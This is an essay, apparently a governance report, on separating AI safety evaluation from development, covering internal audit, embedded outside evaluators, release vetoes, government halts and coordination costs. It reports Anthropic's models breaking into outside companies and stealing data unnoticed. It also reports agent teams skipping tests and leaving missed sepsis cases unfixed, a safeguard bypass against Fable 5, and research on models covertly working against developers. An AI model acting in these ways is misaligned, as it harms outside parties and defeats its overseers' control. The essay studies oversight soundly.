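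A separate team under the same executive stops people from judging their own work, and its manager can promote testers for being good at testing. The team needs its own computing time and a written right to test models without their safeguards, or its manager must bargain for both with colleagues who have deadlines. OpenAI has roughly this structure now, since Saachi Jain runs the safety teams under Mia Glaese, who reports to the chief research officer. People higher up may not notice when this structure fails, because the shared executive settles arguments about worrying test results and the chief executive receives a single agreed view. Asking for the evaluators' own report as well as the shared executive's summary would reduce this danger.

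If the head of safety reports to the chief executive, the head of research can't settle a disagreement between them alone. The chief executive at least knows who objects and why, as NASA's administrator did when he approved Discovery's launch in 2006. But she may care more about launching than about the test results. At Larkfield, the invented lab, the head of safety reported to the president, who still cut a three-week test to five days. The head of safety also needs a budget that the company sets before anyone knows a model's results, a way to reach directors without asking permission, and some protection from dismissal.

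Internal evaluators can also miss problems for reasons unrelated to who manages them. In *The Watchtower Imperative*, a paper mainly about harms to different age groups, Williams and Scurrell (2026) argue that internal testers are mostly adult technical professionals who look for failures they can imagine. A security researcher may recognise manipulation that a child would take for ordinary conversation. Williams and Scurrell conclude that companies can't close such gaps alone. But a lab could narrow them by hiring a wider range of testers, and many outside evaluators are adult engineers too.

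### The Three Lines Model

The Three Lines Model is a standard way for companies to divide risk work among teams to avoid duplication and gaps. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) describes it as popular, especially in finance, although it has critics. The first line makes the company's products and is ultimately responsible for managing the risks. The second line offers expertise and support, but also monitors and challenges the first. The third line is internal audit, which reports to the board and examines how well the company manages risk.

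The four jobs at a lab fit the model roughly as follows.

| Job | Place in the model | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Capability development | First line | Developers create the risk and must manage it |
| Building safeguards | Mostly first line | Safeguards are part of the product, so someone else should test them |
| Evaluating danger | Second line | Evaluators challenge the developers' view of the model |
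| Authorising release | Senior management, with the board overseeing it | Someone has to weigh the evidence and answer for the decision |

None of these jobs belongs to the third line, internal audit. Auditors leave it to the evaluators to test whether a model could help someone build a weapon. They check whether the evaluators had the right version of the model, enough time and enough computing power, and whether executives saw the results. At Larkfield, an internal auditor could have told the board that the president had cut the test short.

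A lab can therefore have an excellent evaluation team and still lack a third line. It can also blur the distinction between lines by giving one person several jobs, as Anthropic does with its Responsible Scaling Officer.

### A function that reports to the board

A board could put the whole evaluation team under its authority. That would protect the chief evaluator's job, but part-time directors can't supervise tests that change from day to day, and developers might start to treat the evaluators as outsiders. Internal audit is a smaller step, in which the head of audit reports to the directors, usually through their audit committee, while the evaluators still report to management.

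Schuett argues that internal auditors could find safety practices that don't work, give directors a more accurate picture of the risk and act as a contact for whistleblowers. Better-informed directors would probably be the largest gain, because a lab's board otherwise gets most of its information from the executives it oversees. Schuett cites research linking internal audit to stronger internal controls and better fraud prevention. This link doesn't prove that auditors caused the improvement, since well-run companies may be more likely to have good auditors. He found no study of the benefits at AI labs.

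He also gives three limits. First, audits create friction, because evaluators who have to explain their work to auditors have less time to do it. Second, senior management can capture the auditors, who may report to the board but need executives' cooperation every week. Directors may also ask those same executives whether the auditors are any good. Third, an audit depends on the auditors' ability to recognise bad practice. An auditor who has never tested a model could confirm that the evaluators followed their procedure without realising that it was too weak to find anything.

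*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) divides what auditors might examine into three levels.

| Level | A question for the auditor | How quickly the answer goes out of date | Cost and disruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Do the tests reveal what the model can really do? | Quickly | High |
| Surrounding systems | Would anyone notice an employee misusing an unreleased model? | More slowly | Medium |
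| Governance | Can a warning reach the people able to stop a release? | Slowest | Low |

Auditing a model gives the most direct evidence about dangerous abilities, but new ways of tricking models can soon make the results obsolete. Gomez and colleagues put the gap between major releases at about 110 days, so a lab that audited its models once a year would release about three between audits. They therefore recommend auditing different subjects at different frequencies. A lab might review its governance annually, and its tests whenever it changes them or has a serious incident.

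A lab must also decide who audits it. Its own employees can see secrets with less risk of a leak, but outsiders are more independent. Gomez and colleagues favour having an internal chief audit executive bring in outside specialists and give them different levels of access. The lab can limit how long these specialists can see sensitive material, or make them study it in a controlled space called a "clean room".

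Governance is a sensible place to start, because it costs least and would expose a problem like Larkfield's. But a lab that stops there could earn a clean report for promptly sending its board the results of poor tests. The auditors eventually need someone who can judge the quality of the tests.

### How much an outside audit can establish

Brundage and colleagues propose outside audits that would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by models, information security, and social effects such as addiction to AI. Auditors would also examine the company as a whole, because tests of a single model can miss weak security or a poor decision-making process.

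The paper sets out four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence to place in an audit's conclusions. They don't rate a lab's safety, so even a very thorough audit might conclude that a lab is dangerous. Level 1 was the best practice when the paper appeared in January 2026. Auditors at this level depend heavily on what the company gives them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At level 2, they see more confidential information, rely less on the company's statements and assess risks across the organisation. At level 4, they could rule out any deception serious enough to matter.

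Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for frontier AI generally and say the leading companies should reach level 2 soon. They judge that levels 3 and 4 aren't yet feasible. A board or regulator reading an audit today should therefore assume that a lab determined to deceive its auditors might have succeeded.

Even an accurate audit can become misleading within days or weeks if the lab changes the model. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, and to withdraw the finding automatically when those conditions no longer hold. They would also require auditors to disclose financial ties and to wait before moving between a lab and an auditing job. Standard contracts would make it harder for labs to shop around for a lenient auditor.

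### Outside evaluators working inside the lab

Outsiders have usually tested models shortly before release. OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing* describes somewhat deeper access, with some testers receiving early versions, models with fewer safeguards, or the models' written reasoning. Outsiders can learn a lot about a model from such access, but much less about whether the company notices when a model misbehaves.

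*Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by Apollo Research, which tests whether models covertly work against their developers, argues for placing evaluators inside labs. Testing a nearly finished model could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, which happened much earlier in development. Apollo had a stake in the argument because it was preparing to do this work, but the example supports it. So does a case described in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026). Anthropic's models broke into three outside companies and stole data from one, and no one at Anthropic noticed until it checked its records months later, after OpenAI's announcement. An outsider with regular access to those records might have found the break-ins sooner.

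In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to slow the growth of their models' capabilities. He committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and wanted other labs to do the same. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety promises, report incidents and help to assess training as well as finished models. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reported the commitment on 12 September, and Sam Altman promised similar access at OpenAI the same day.

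Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October 2026, announced that a METR team had started to receive employee-like access. The company was also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which introduced pilots with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms of these arrangements differ a good deal.

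| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Office space, laptops and internal tools roughly like those of Anthropic's own risk staff | Selected models, training data and monitoring records, and approved employees | A handful of models and selected alignment tests, with more on request |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto but can require redactions in set categories | OpenAI can ask to remove confidential details, but not because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can ask for redactions, and Transluce can't publish results about models used only internally |

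According to Sizov's Ukrainian report on METR's employee-level access (2026), which quotes the company, Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to METR's six researchers as they would to colleagues working on similar risks. At OpenAI, Apollo's six evaluators must involve the company before having a substantive conversation with an employee it hasn't approved in advance. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and said that employees "help you find your blind spots". An evaluator who can speak only to approved people is less likely to hear about a problem that nobody thought to mention in the formal documents.

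The pilots fall short of Altman's promise. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners but noted that OpenAI linked the pilots to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and didn't mention Altman's pledge. The Accord commits companies to work with outside auditors or evaluators, so OpenAI may have met that commitment without meeting Altman's stronger one.

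The partners also have different relationships with OpenAI. METR will set its own priorities, within agreed limits, when it looks for misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce is taking no payment, but OpenAI provides the computing power and approves the staff. Goodfire will study models' internal workings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, which Mowshowitz thought looked like contract work. He also relayed a report in *The Information* that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly refused, but an assessor that might sell itself to the lab has a reason to stay on good terms with it.

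Transluce will send its full, unredacted findings to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and can raise concerns with the committee directly. The committee otherwise relies mostly on OpenAI's own staff for information, so this condition could matter more than Transluce's limited access. Transluce was due to start in early December, so nobody yet knows what the committee will do with the report.

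In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Publishing that disagreement is good evidence that METR reached its own conclusions.

Outsiders can't easily judge who was right. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors move faster. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public from this assessment. Three weeks earlier it had described narrower redaction categories for the embedded team, though those terms may cover different work. METR could at least disclose that the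 redactions affected the evidence for its conclusions; otherwise, readers might have mistaken a heavily redacted report for a complete one.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answered "No" a month before METR's team started, arguing that METR had too few staff and no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. METR had acknowledged that some of its staff had strong social ties to lab employees and that it shared a research centre with some of them. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place in banks, but those supervisors work for a regulator with legal power over the bank, while METR is at Anthropic by invitation. METR's main power is publicity, and NPR reported that METR's findings led to calls for new regulation.

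In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo warned that embedding evaluators may achieve little if they lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions. A lab could address the last problem by requiring executives to answer an evaluator's objection in writing before they act. Evaluators who spend years in the same offices could also come to think like the staff, which is a reason to rotate them.

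A government could give embedded evaluators a legal right to stay. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, as Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). The companies presumably couldn't remove them for writing an unwelcome report. Most of the draft's measures wouldn't take effect for 18 months, and the government would have to find enough people who understood frontier models. The FAA's experience with Boeing suggests that legal authority is of limited use without such people.

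### A wholly outside body

An outside body can have its own leaders, budget and legal powers, so a lab's chief executive can't replace its evaluators or cut their pay. It can also compare practices across labs. Freedman and Hadfield favour outside evaluation, arguing that the public currently learns about failures only when companies choose to disclose them. They supported the FRONTIER Act, a bill that would license Independent Verification Organizations to judge whether labs' safety frameworks keep catastrophic risks within acceptable limits. By December the sponsor had revised the bill, but Congress had not passed it.

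Such a body would still need access to the lab's models, records and staff. If it can't demand that access by law, it may evaluate only what the lab chooses to show it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, describes outside assessments as a complement to companies' own tests. The companies have an interest in that view, but they are right that an outsider who arrives late in development will miss much of what happened earlier. Outside verification works best when the lab already keeps good records of its own testing.

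Freedman and Hadfield hope licensing would create a market for verification and attract engineers, auditors and eventually insurers. A market would ease the shortage of experts, but if labs could choose and pay their verifiers, strict verifiers might lose customers to lenient ones. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation from firms with poor standards. A regulator could also assign verifiers to labs and pay the verifiers from a fee every lab owes regardless of the findings.

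Freedman and Hadfield compare AI with aviation, where Boeing doesn't decide alone whether a plane is ready to fly. But the 737 MAX showed how much an understaffed regulator can leave to the manufacturer. An outside body without enough staff may also accept a lab's own tests with little checking. The public would then believe the judgement was independent when the developer's own employees had made it.

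### Whether safety staff should leave

All these arrangements depend on where skilled people choose to work. In an October 2026 essay, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, urged safety-minded staff to leave the frontier labs. The case for leaving is strongest for people whose employer benefits from their reputation but does little with their findings. Someone who moves to an outside evaluator no longer depends on the lab for pay or promotion, and adds to the workforce that any serious system of outside checks would need.

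The reply is that she would lose access and influence. At OpenAI she could read her colleagues' messages and question a plan before training began, while the assessors who arrived in November can't read Slack and must work within agreed limits. If the most cautious employees all left, those who remained might also be less likely to object. But access is much less useful if managers limit testing, and insiders can easily overestimate their influence. An evaluator deciding whether to stay could check whether anything she found in the past year changed a safeguard or delayed a launch.

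## Assigning the authority to release, delay or stop a model

Even if a lab gives its evaluators a protected budget and lets outsiders check their work, its chief executive may still launch a model over everyone's objections. At Larkfield, the invented lab, President Varga cut a test short and then approved the launch. Putting the evaluators under the board would have protected the test, but the launch would still have been her choice. The board therefore has to decide who may release a model and who may stop one, separately from deciding who tests it.

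A company could choose among four rules. Under an advisory rule, the head of safety makes a recommendation and the chief executive decides, which is roughly how OpenAI's management works. Under a two-key rule, both must agree. Under a veto rule, the head of safety can refuse a release and only the board can override the refusal. Under an outside rule, a regulator or another external body decides.

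### How the rules work under strain

Under an advisory rule, the chief executive makes the final decision, so disagreements end quickly and cannot deadlock. If a released model turns out to be dangerous, she can withdraw it in minutes, provided someone reaches her and she believes the warning. The rule is weakest for a model that only employees use. There is no launch date to prompt a recommendation, so a research team might work with the model for weeks before the chief executive learns that she has a decision to make.

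Under a two-key rule, two people must both approve a decision, so when they disagree they negotiate, perhaps over a smaller launch. If they can't agree, whatever is already happening continues. A deadlock before launch delays the release, but a deadlock after launch keeps the model on sale if both must also agree to withdraw it. The lab should therefore require both people's approval to release a model but let either of them stop it. It should also require both approvals before employees start using the model, because a deadlock after that would leave it running inside the company.

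A veto rule sends disputes to the board, ideally with a written case from each side. The rule needs a deadline and a default in case the directors split evenly or fail to meet. If a refusal lapsed after five days without a vote, the chief executive could win by preventing a meeting. Letting the refusal stand is usually safer, since a lab can release a model late but can't always undo a release. In an emergency, the head of safety can withdraw the model first and explain the decision to the board afterwards. For internal work, a veto over every experiment would practically put her in charge of research. It would work better to limit that veto to a short list of triggers, such as the first wide use of a model by staff or a plan to give its agents access to the internet.

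An outside body can refuse a release even when everyone at the lab wants to launch. It may not hear about disagreement within the lab, because the lab sends a single application, so the evaluators need their own way to reach the outside body. A slow review has the same effect as a refusal unless the law sets a deadline. After a release, the body can order a halt over the lab's objections, but it will usually know less than the lab does. It can't rule on a model used only internally if nobody has to tell it that the model exists.

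Requiring outside checks on a model also doesn't necessarily give an outsider the authority to stop its release. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objected that the July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act, since revised, left developers free to release models that posed a serious threat. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that one proposed release gate would work only if the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing office, had enough staff and tools. It adds that, because there are only about five frontier labs, the government might assess them faster and more independently than a new market of private assessors could.

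### Three more weeks

Larkfield requires stronger safeguards for any model that scores 50% or more on a set of 100 hacking tasks. Its new model scores 46%, but with so few tasks, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 56%. Lindqvist, the head of assurance, wants three more weeks to run more tasks with better tools. A rival launches tomorrow, and Okafor, the head of development, expects customers to sign long contracts with whichever company launches first.

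Suppose they all agree that there is a 30% chance that the model is over the threshold, and that if it is, three weeks of testing has an 80% chance of revealing this in time to add the safeguards. Releasing such a model without them would cause $500 million of harm on average. Waiting would therefore prevent $120 million of expected harm (0.3 × 0.8 × $500 million) and cost Larkfield $60 million in sales. But if Larkfield would pay for only 40% of the harm, waiting would save the company just $48 million, which is less than the lost sales. Varga would therefore launch, although someone who counted everyone's losses would wait.

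| Rule | Who has to make the case | Likely result | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety advises | Lindqvist, who must show danger with an ambiguous score | Launch tomorrow | Varga |
| Both must agree | Varga, who must persuade Lindqvist | A limited launch or a three-week wait | Both, so each can blame the other |
| Safety may refuse | Varga, who must persuade the board | A wait, unless the directors override | Lindqvist for the delay, or the directors for the override |
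| An outside body decides | Larkfield, if it needs approval; the body, if it can only block | A wait if Larkfield needs approval; probably a launch if it doesn't | The body for its decision, Larkfield for the evidence it supplied |

Nobody disputes the score, so the outcome largely depends on who bears the burden of proof. A board can reduce this effect by deciding in advance how to interpret an ambiguous score. OpenAI did something like this with Astra, which it began to restrict when it could no longer rule out a dangerous level of ability.

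The veto rule improves the decision only if the directors count harm to outsiders. If they compare $48 million with $60 million, they will override Lindqvist for the same reason that Varga wanted to launch. They would also have only an evening to decide, and would know less about the test than either Lindqvist or Varga.

Only the outside body could make the rival wait too, if it has authority over both companies. That would remove much of the pressure to launch tomorrow. Under the other rules, Lindqvist is asking Larkfield to give up sales that may go to a less careful company.

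As a compromise, Larkfield could launch the model to only twenty vetted customers while the tests continue. This would keep out most malicious users and save some of the sales, but it would protect less against theft or against the model taking harmful actions nobody asked for.

### Washington steps in

In June 2026 the US government twice acted much like an outside body with the final say, although no law had clearly given it that role. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), that called for a voluntary scheme in which developers could give the government access to models with advanced hacking abilities for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. The order expressly did not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance.

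Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public a week later, alongside Mythos 5, the less restricted version for trusted partners. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to Anthropic said the company had told the government the release date several times and heard no objection. On the night of 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had bypassed the safeguards. At least five other companies also called. Officials spent hours the next morning trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. The company's side said the government then gave it 90 minutes to withdraw the model, without explaining the threat.

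At 5:21 that afternoon, the Commerce Department issued a letter barring all foreign nationals from both models. The ban covered Anthropic's foreign employees, so it restricted internal use as well as sales. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality and withdrew the models from everyone that night.

The two sides disagreed about the evidence. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the bypass made a cyber weapon operable and accused Anthropic of refusing to fix the bypass or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. In one case, Fable had also shown how to exploit a flaw. Every other model Anthropic later tested could produce the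 same demonstration, including its own older, less capable Haiku 4.5.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and both models were back the next day. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a new filter blocked the technique more than 99% of the time but also stopped more harmless coding requests. The company said CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. If Anthropic's tests were right, the government had kept a product from hundreds of millions of people for almost three weeks because of an ability that was available elsewhere.

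The government never published its legal basis. Rozenshtein, a law professor, thought it had probably used export rules that treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner as an export, and he found that basis plausible. But those rules haven't traditionally covered foreigners who use American software remotely, and an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog questioned whether access to a model counted as a controlled "release".

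Two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, before launch. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first request of its kind. On 26 June, OpenAI first released the model to around 20 companies whose participation the government had approved, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI objected that such a process should not become the "long-term default". It released the model widely on 9 July, after tests by CAISI and what Sam Altman called "many changes", as Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reported.

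A source had described the government's decision on GPT-5.6 as a green light, but a White House official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that "no such permission is required or granted" and that release decisions "rest entirely with the companies". This left nobody clearly responsible. If GPT-5.6 had caused a disaster, OpenAI could have pointed to the government's tests, and the government could have replied that OpenAI was free to ignore them. In October the administration had still not published its review framework. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, called the system "de facto" licensing.

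These events showed that the government could get a model withdrawn within a day, but not that it had a good procedure for deciding when to do so. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* called export control the "least answerable instrument" available. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but only through a transparent process set out in law. Mowshowitz wrote in *The Once And Future Fable #3* that the White House needs the power to take a model offline and deserves some deference in an emergency, but that someone has to examine the evidence afterward. He also thought Anthropic should have withdrawn Fable when asked.

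He was probably right. A voluntary pause of a day or two would have harmed Anthropic much less than the ban, and the company could have argued about the evidence in the meantime. But if any alarming report were enough to trigger a pause, a competitor could take a product offline just by calling one in. A lab needs to decide beforehand how serious a report must be to justify a pause. Anthropic has begun drafting a scale for this with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a bypass on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, and how easy it is to use and to find.

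### Stopping a model that is already running

In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026), a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, uses both June interventions to argue that halting a model takes much more than the technical means to shut it off. Perez asks what people are technically able to stop, who may stop it, what evidence justifies doing so, and whose knowledge counts. Anthropic could cut off access to Fable, but everything else was in dispute, including who should have the final say on whether the model was safe.

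Perez had two language models from different labs independently classify about 1,400 reported incidents of harm involving AI. In roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents he kept, nobody stopped the system. Where someone might have stopped it but didn't, the obstacle was usually a lack of clear authority in cases of deepfakes, fraud and biased risk scores, and a lack of technical means in cases involving physical harm or AI agents.

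A database of incidents will mostly leave out systems that someone stopped in time, so the 80% figure doesn't show how often people fail to prevent harm. A lab can learn more from the difference between the obstacles. A veto won't help the head of safety halt an agent that is already running on a customer's computers with its own passwords. Someone also has to be able to revoke those passwords, and the lab should test this in advance.

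Halting a model can also cause harm. Perez compares AI with a chemical plant, where an abrupt shutdown can cause the leak it was supposed to prevent. When Fable became unavailable, people using it to find and fix software flaws lost access too. A lab should therefore let one person order a short halt but require more evidence and more people to extend it. It should also set out what must happen before the model returns. Perez examined forty laws, policies and other documents on AI governance and found binding requirements to stop a system in only seven. None fully specified how to coordinate a halt or when operation could resume. He also found no frontier developer whose safety framework provided for halting a model already running, though OpenAI has a separate procedure for pausing suspicious work inside the company.

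### Three questions and two clocks

Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, put three questions to every organisation that builds, funds, regulates or uses frontier AI:

1. Which person on the inside has the power to refuse, and which one is accountable for an approval?
2. Which outsiders review the decision, and what power do they have if they object to it?
3. What will the organisation do if AI systems start producing new ones too quickly for people to examine them?

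An acceptable answer must name the person responsible for the decision, give the date the arrangement began, and include a number that someone else can measure, such as how many decisions changed after a challenge. It must also describe a stop that someone has used or tested under independent observation, or state that there hasn't been one.

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that the outside check be a supervisor who works inside the lab but is paid from a fund that several labs support. A published list would set out what the supervisor could halt, including training runs above a certain size, releases of models above a certain level of ability, and agents working outside a sealed test environment. The lab could not dismiss the supervisor, who would have an insider's knowledge and an outside body's veto, and could act on some dangers that arise before release. At first, however, the arrangement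 would rest on a contract, and a lab facing an expensive halt might withdraw. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that lasting oversight would need a law.

To show whether safety review is keeping pace with development, a lab would publish how long each new generation of models took to build and how long an independent team took to complete a review whose contents were fixed beforehand. If building took 20 weeks for one generation and 10 for the next, while the review took 8 weeks both times, the reviewers would be under growing pressure even though they were working as fast as before. These times don't measure whether a model is safe, since a long review can still be done badly.

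The more useful measure is what they call review debt, the questions from one model generation that are still unanswered when the lab starts on the next. They want labs to state in advance which reviews must be finished before each major step. If Larkfield had done this, it would have decided, before anyone knew the rival's launch date, whether Lindqvist got her three weeks. A lab can shift both clocks by changing the dates it reports for the start of training or the end of a review, so an outsider should eventually record those dates.

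### Does a named person help, or just take the blame?

Perez describes an accident that supports naming one person to hold this authority. In February 2026 a man became trapped at the bottom of an escalator at a station near Boston. For more than twenty minutes riders passed him without pressing the stop button, though any of them could have, and he died ten days later. A committee can fail in a similar way if every member assumes that another will object.

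But a name on a release form may be of little use. In Larkfield's first dispute, the form would have shown that Varga approved a model after evaluators found no evidence that it crossed the threshold, which sounds responsible. Rosenbacke and colleagues want the record to also include earlier decisions, such as which evaluations the lab ran. An entry showing that Varga cut a three-week test to five days would be more informative than her signature on the release form.

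The named person also needs real power. If Larkfield made Lindqvist responsible for release decisions while Varga still controlled her staff and computing time, Lindqvist would take the blame for choices she couldn't properly make. Sweden's constitution of 1809 offers a better model. A royal decision was void unless a minister signed it. The minister, rather than the king, answered for the decision, but could block it by refusing to sign.

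Someone with real power may still choose whatever is easiest to defend if they fear personal blame. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare this to a surgeon who keeps his death rate low by turning away the sickest patients. They would judge the decision by what people knew at the time, and by whether the decision-maker disclosed the evidence, admitted the uncertainty, answered warnings in writing and did not punish critics. By that standard, if Varga gave a serious reason for launching over Lindqvist's objection, she could still defend herself after an accident, though the public would probably be less forgiving after a disaster.

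Naming a decision owner takes little effort and is likely to help, but there is little evidence on how much. Rosenbacke and colleagues list fifty older mechanisms, from football referees to the two keys needed to launch a nuclear missile, but say these are illustrations, not proof that the idea will work for AI. Three of the four researchers disclose that they also work on tools for reviewing decisions.

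### The veto that nobody uses

Critics of a veto can argue that its holder will end up either timid or ignored. Refusing a launch has an obvious cost, which in Larkfield's case is $60 million. If Lindqvist's refusal prevents a disaster, she can't prove that one would have happened. She may therefore save her veto for a danger that is beyond doubt, but test results before a release are rarely that clear. Switzerland's financial regulator worried about the bank Credit Suisse for years but never used its strongest powers before the bank collapsed in 2023.

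If the person who approves releases refuses often, developers may start to avoid her. They could describe a new model as a minor update, or consult her only after they have given customers a release date. The board might also get used to overriding her.

Giving Lindqvist smaller powers as well is the best answer to the worry about timidity. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that bank supervisors use questions and warnings far more often than their power to close a bank. Larkfield could let Lindqvist delay any release once, for up to three weeks, without proving that the model is dangerous. A longer refusal would go to the board. Because everyone would know how long a delay could last, reasonable doubt would be enough to justify one, and developers would have a reason to involve her early. The lab should also record when she chose not to act, so that silence isn't always the safest choice for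 her career.

Stopping people from ignoring her is harder, because she depends on developers for information and on directors for support. Publishing each override, with the reasons and the name of whoever made it, would at least make ignoring her more uncomfortable. NASA's administrator had to take that kind of responsibility when he launched Discovery against his safety chief's advice. A veto doesn't always meet resistance. OpenAI's safety committee met none when it requested two delays, according to its chair. If Larkfield's directors overrode Lindqvist every time, they would have returned to an advisory rule without admitting it, and a yearly count of refusals and overrides would make that obvious.

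## Estimating and reducing the costs of coordination

Separating evaluation from development always has coordination costs. Larkfield, the hypothetical lab, could give its head of assurance her own budget and the power to delay a release, and still end up with worse tests because the developers had stopped talking to her staff. A board can estimate these costs before it separates the two functions and reduce several of them afterwards.

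### Six costs and how to notice them

Delays usually build up between tasks, as evaluators wait for a copy of the model, then for free machines to run it on, and then for a committee to meet and consider the results. Schuett notes that OpenAI spent six months on safety research and risk assessment before releasing GPT-4. He thinks internal auditors would probably have found flaws in the methods, which could have added weeks or months.

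DORA's *Streamlining change approval*, which presents research on software delivery, reports that approval by a senior manager or an outside board slowed ordinary software changes, with no evidence that fewer of them failed. Slow approvals tend to lead to larger, less frequent releases, which are probably riskier. Most software changes are easy to reverse, though, so this is weak evidence about a check meant to catch a rare disaster. DORA suggests measuring how long changes wait for outside approval, and a lab could do the same. If a model spends nine of its twelve days of review in queues, the lab can save time without shortening any test.

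Duplication is easiest to see in the computing bill. Two departments may write separate software for the same tests and use twice the machine time to get slightly different scores. Some of this duplication is worth paying for because a second team can catch the first one's mistakes, but it is a waste if nobody compares the results. Gomez and colleagues describe a related problem in joint audits by employees and outside specialists, where unclear roles can lead people to repeat each other's work and leave them unsure who is responsible for a finding. A lab can look for tests that both departments ran on the same version of a model and check whether either team used the other's score.

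Developers also have a reason to say less to someone who can delay their launch. Without lying, they can answer only the question asked, or describe a training run without mentioning the strange behaviour halfway through. Some defenders of the dual hat similarly feared that an NSA with its own director would hide its access to enemy networks from Cyber Command. ISTQB's *CTFL Syllabus v4.0.1* (2024), a training text for professional software testers, warns that independent testers may become isolated from the developers or end up in an adversarial relationship with them. A lab probably has this problem if its evaluators keep learning important facts about a model from the launch announcement.

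Evaluators who leave development gradually lose touch with its methods. Developers are usually the first to find better ways to get results from a model, and they may not think to tell the evaluators. ISTQB also teaches that tests become less effective at finding new defects with repetition, so a team that keeps last year's tests will catch less even if it runs them perfectly. The clearest evidence that evaluators have fallen behind is a developer or customer getting a model to do something the evaluators had reported it couldn't do.

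Separation also sends more disputes to the top of the organization. When two departments share a boss, she can settle an argument about machine time for a test in an afternoon. If they have separate bosses, the same argument may go to the chief executive or the directors, who have less time and know less about the test. A lab should count the disputes that reach the top and look at what they concern. Disagreements over whether a model is dangerous belong at that level, unlike those over who gets forty machines for a weekend. If no disputes reach the top, staff may agree about everything, or they may have given up on raising disagreements.

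Finally, developers may stop feeling responsible for safety once a separate department handles it. ISTQB lists this among the drawbacks of independent testing, but doesn't say how often it happens. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, found a similar effect among AI agents. They asked Anthropic's Claude models to write software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but the data made it impossible to meet both targets. In some runs one agent did all the work, and in others a manager agent divided it among eight coding agents that used the same model.

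With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the experiment, software written by a team caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than software written by a single agent. The team's agents were less likely to test the finished system, to discover that it was missing patients, or to try to fix the problem once they had found it. Across five models, these three behaviours accounted for 84% of the difference between teams and single agents. In a second task, building a system to recommend news articles, teams again tended to take less responsibility, but this explained much less of the gap in safety.

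Having the agents review each other's work didn't reliably help, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Telling every coder it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system didn't reliably help either. The most reliable remedy was for the manager to write down the safety requirements and make one coder the safety lead, with authority to change any file. In a third set of tasks, writing business proposals, the safety lead was outside the normal chain of delegation but still had authority over the team. This also worked in the model with the clearest problem.

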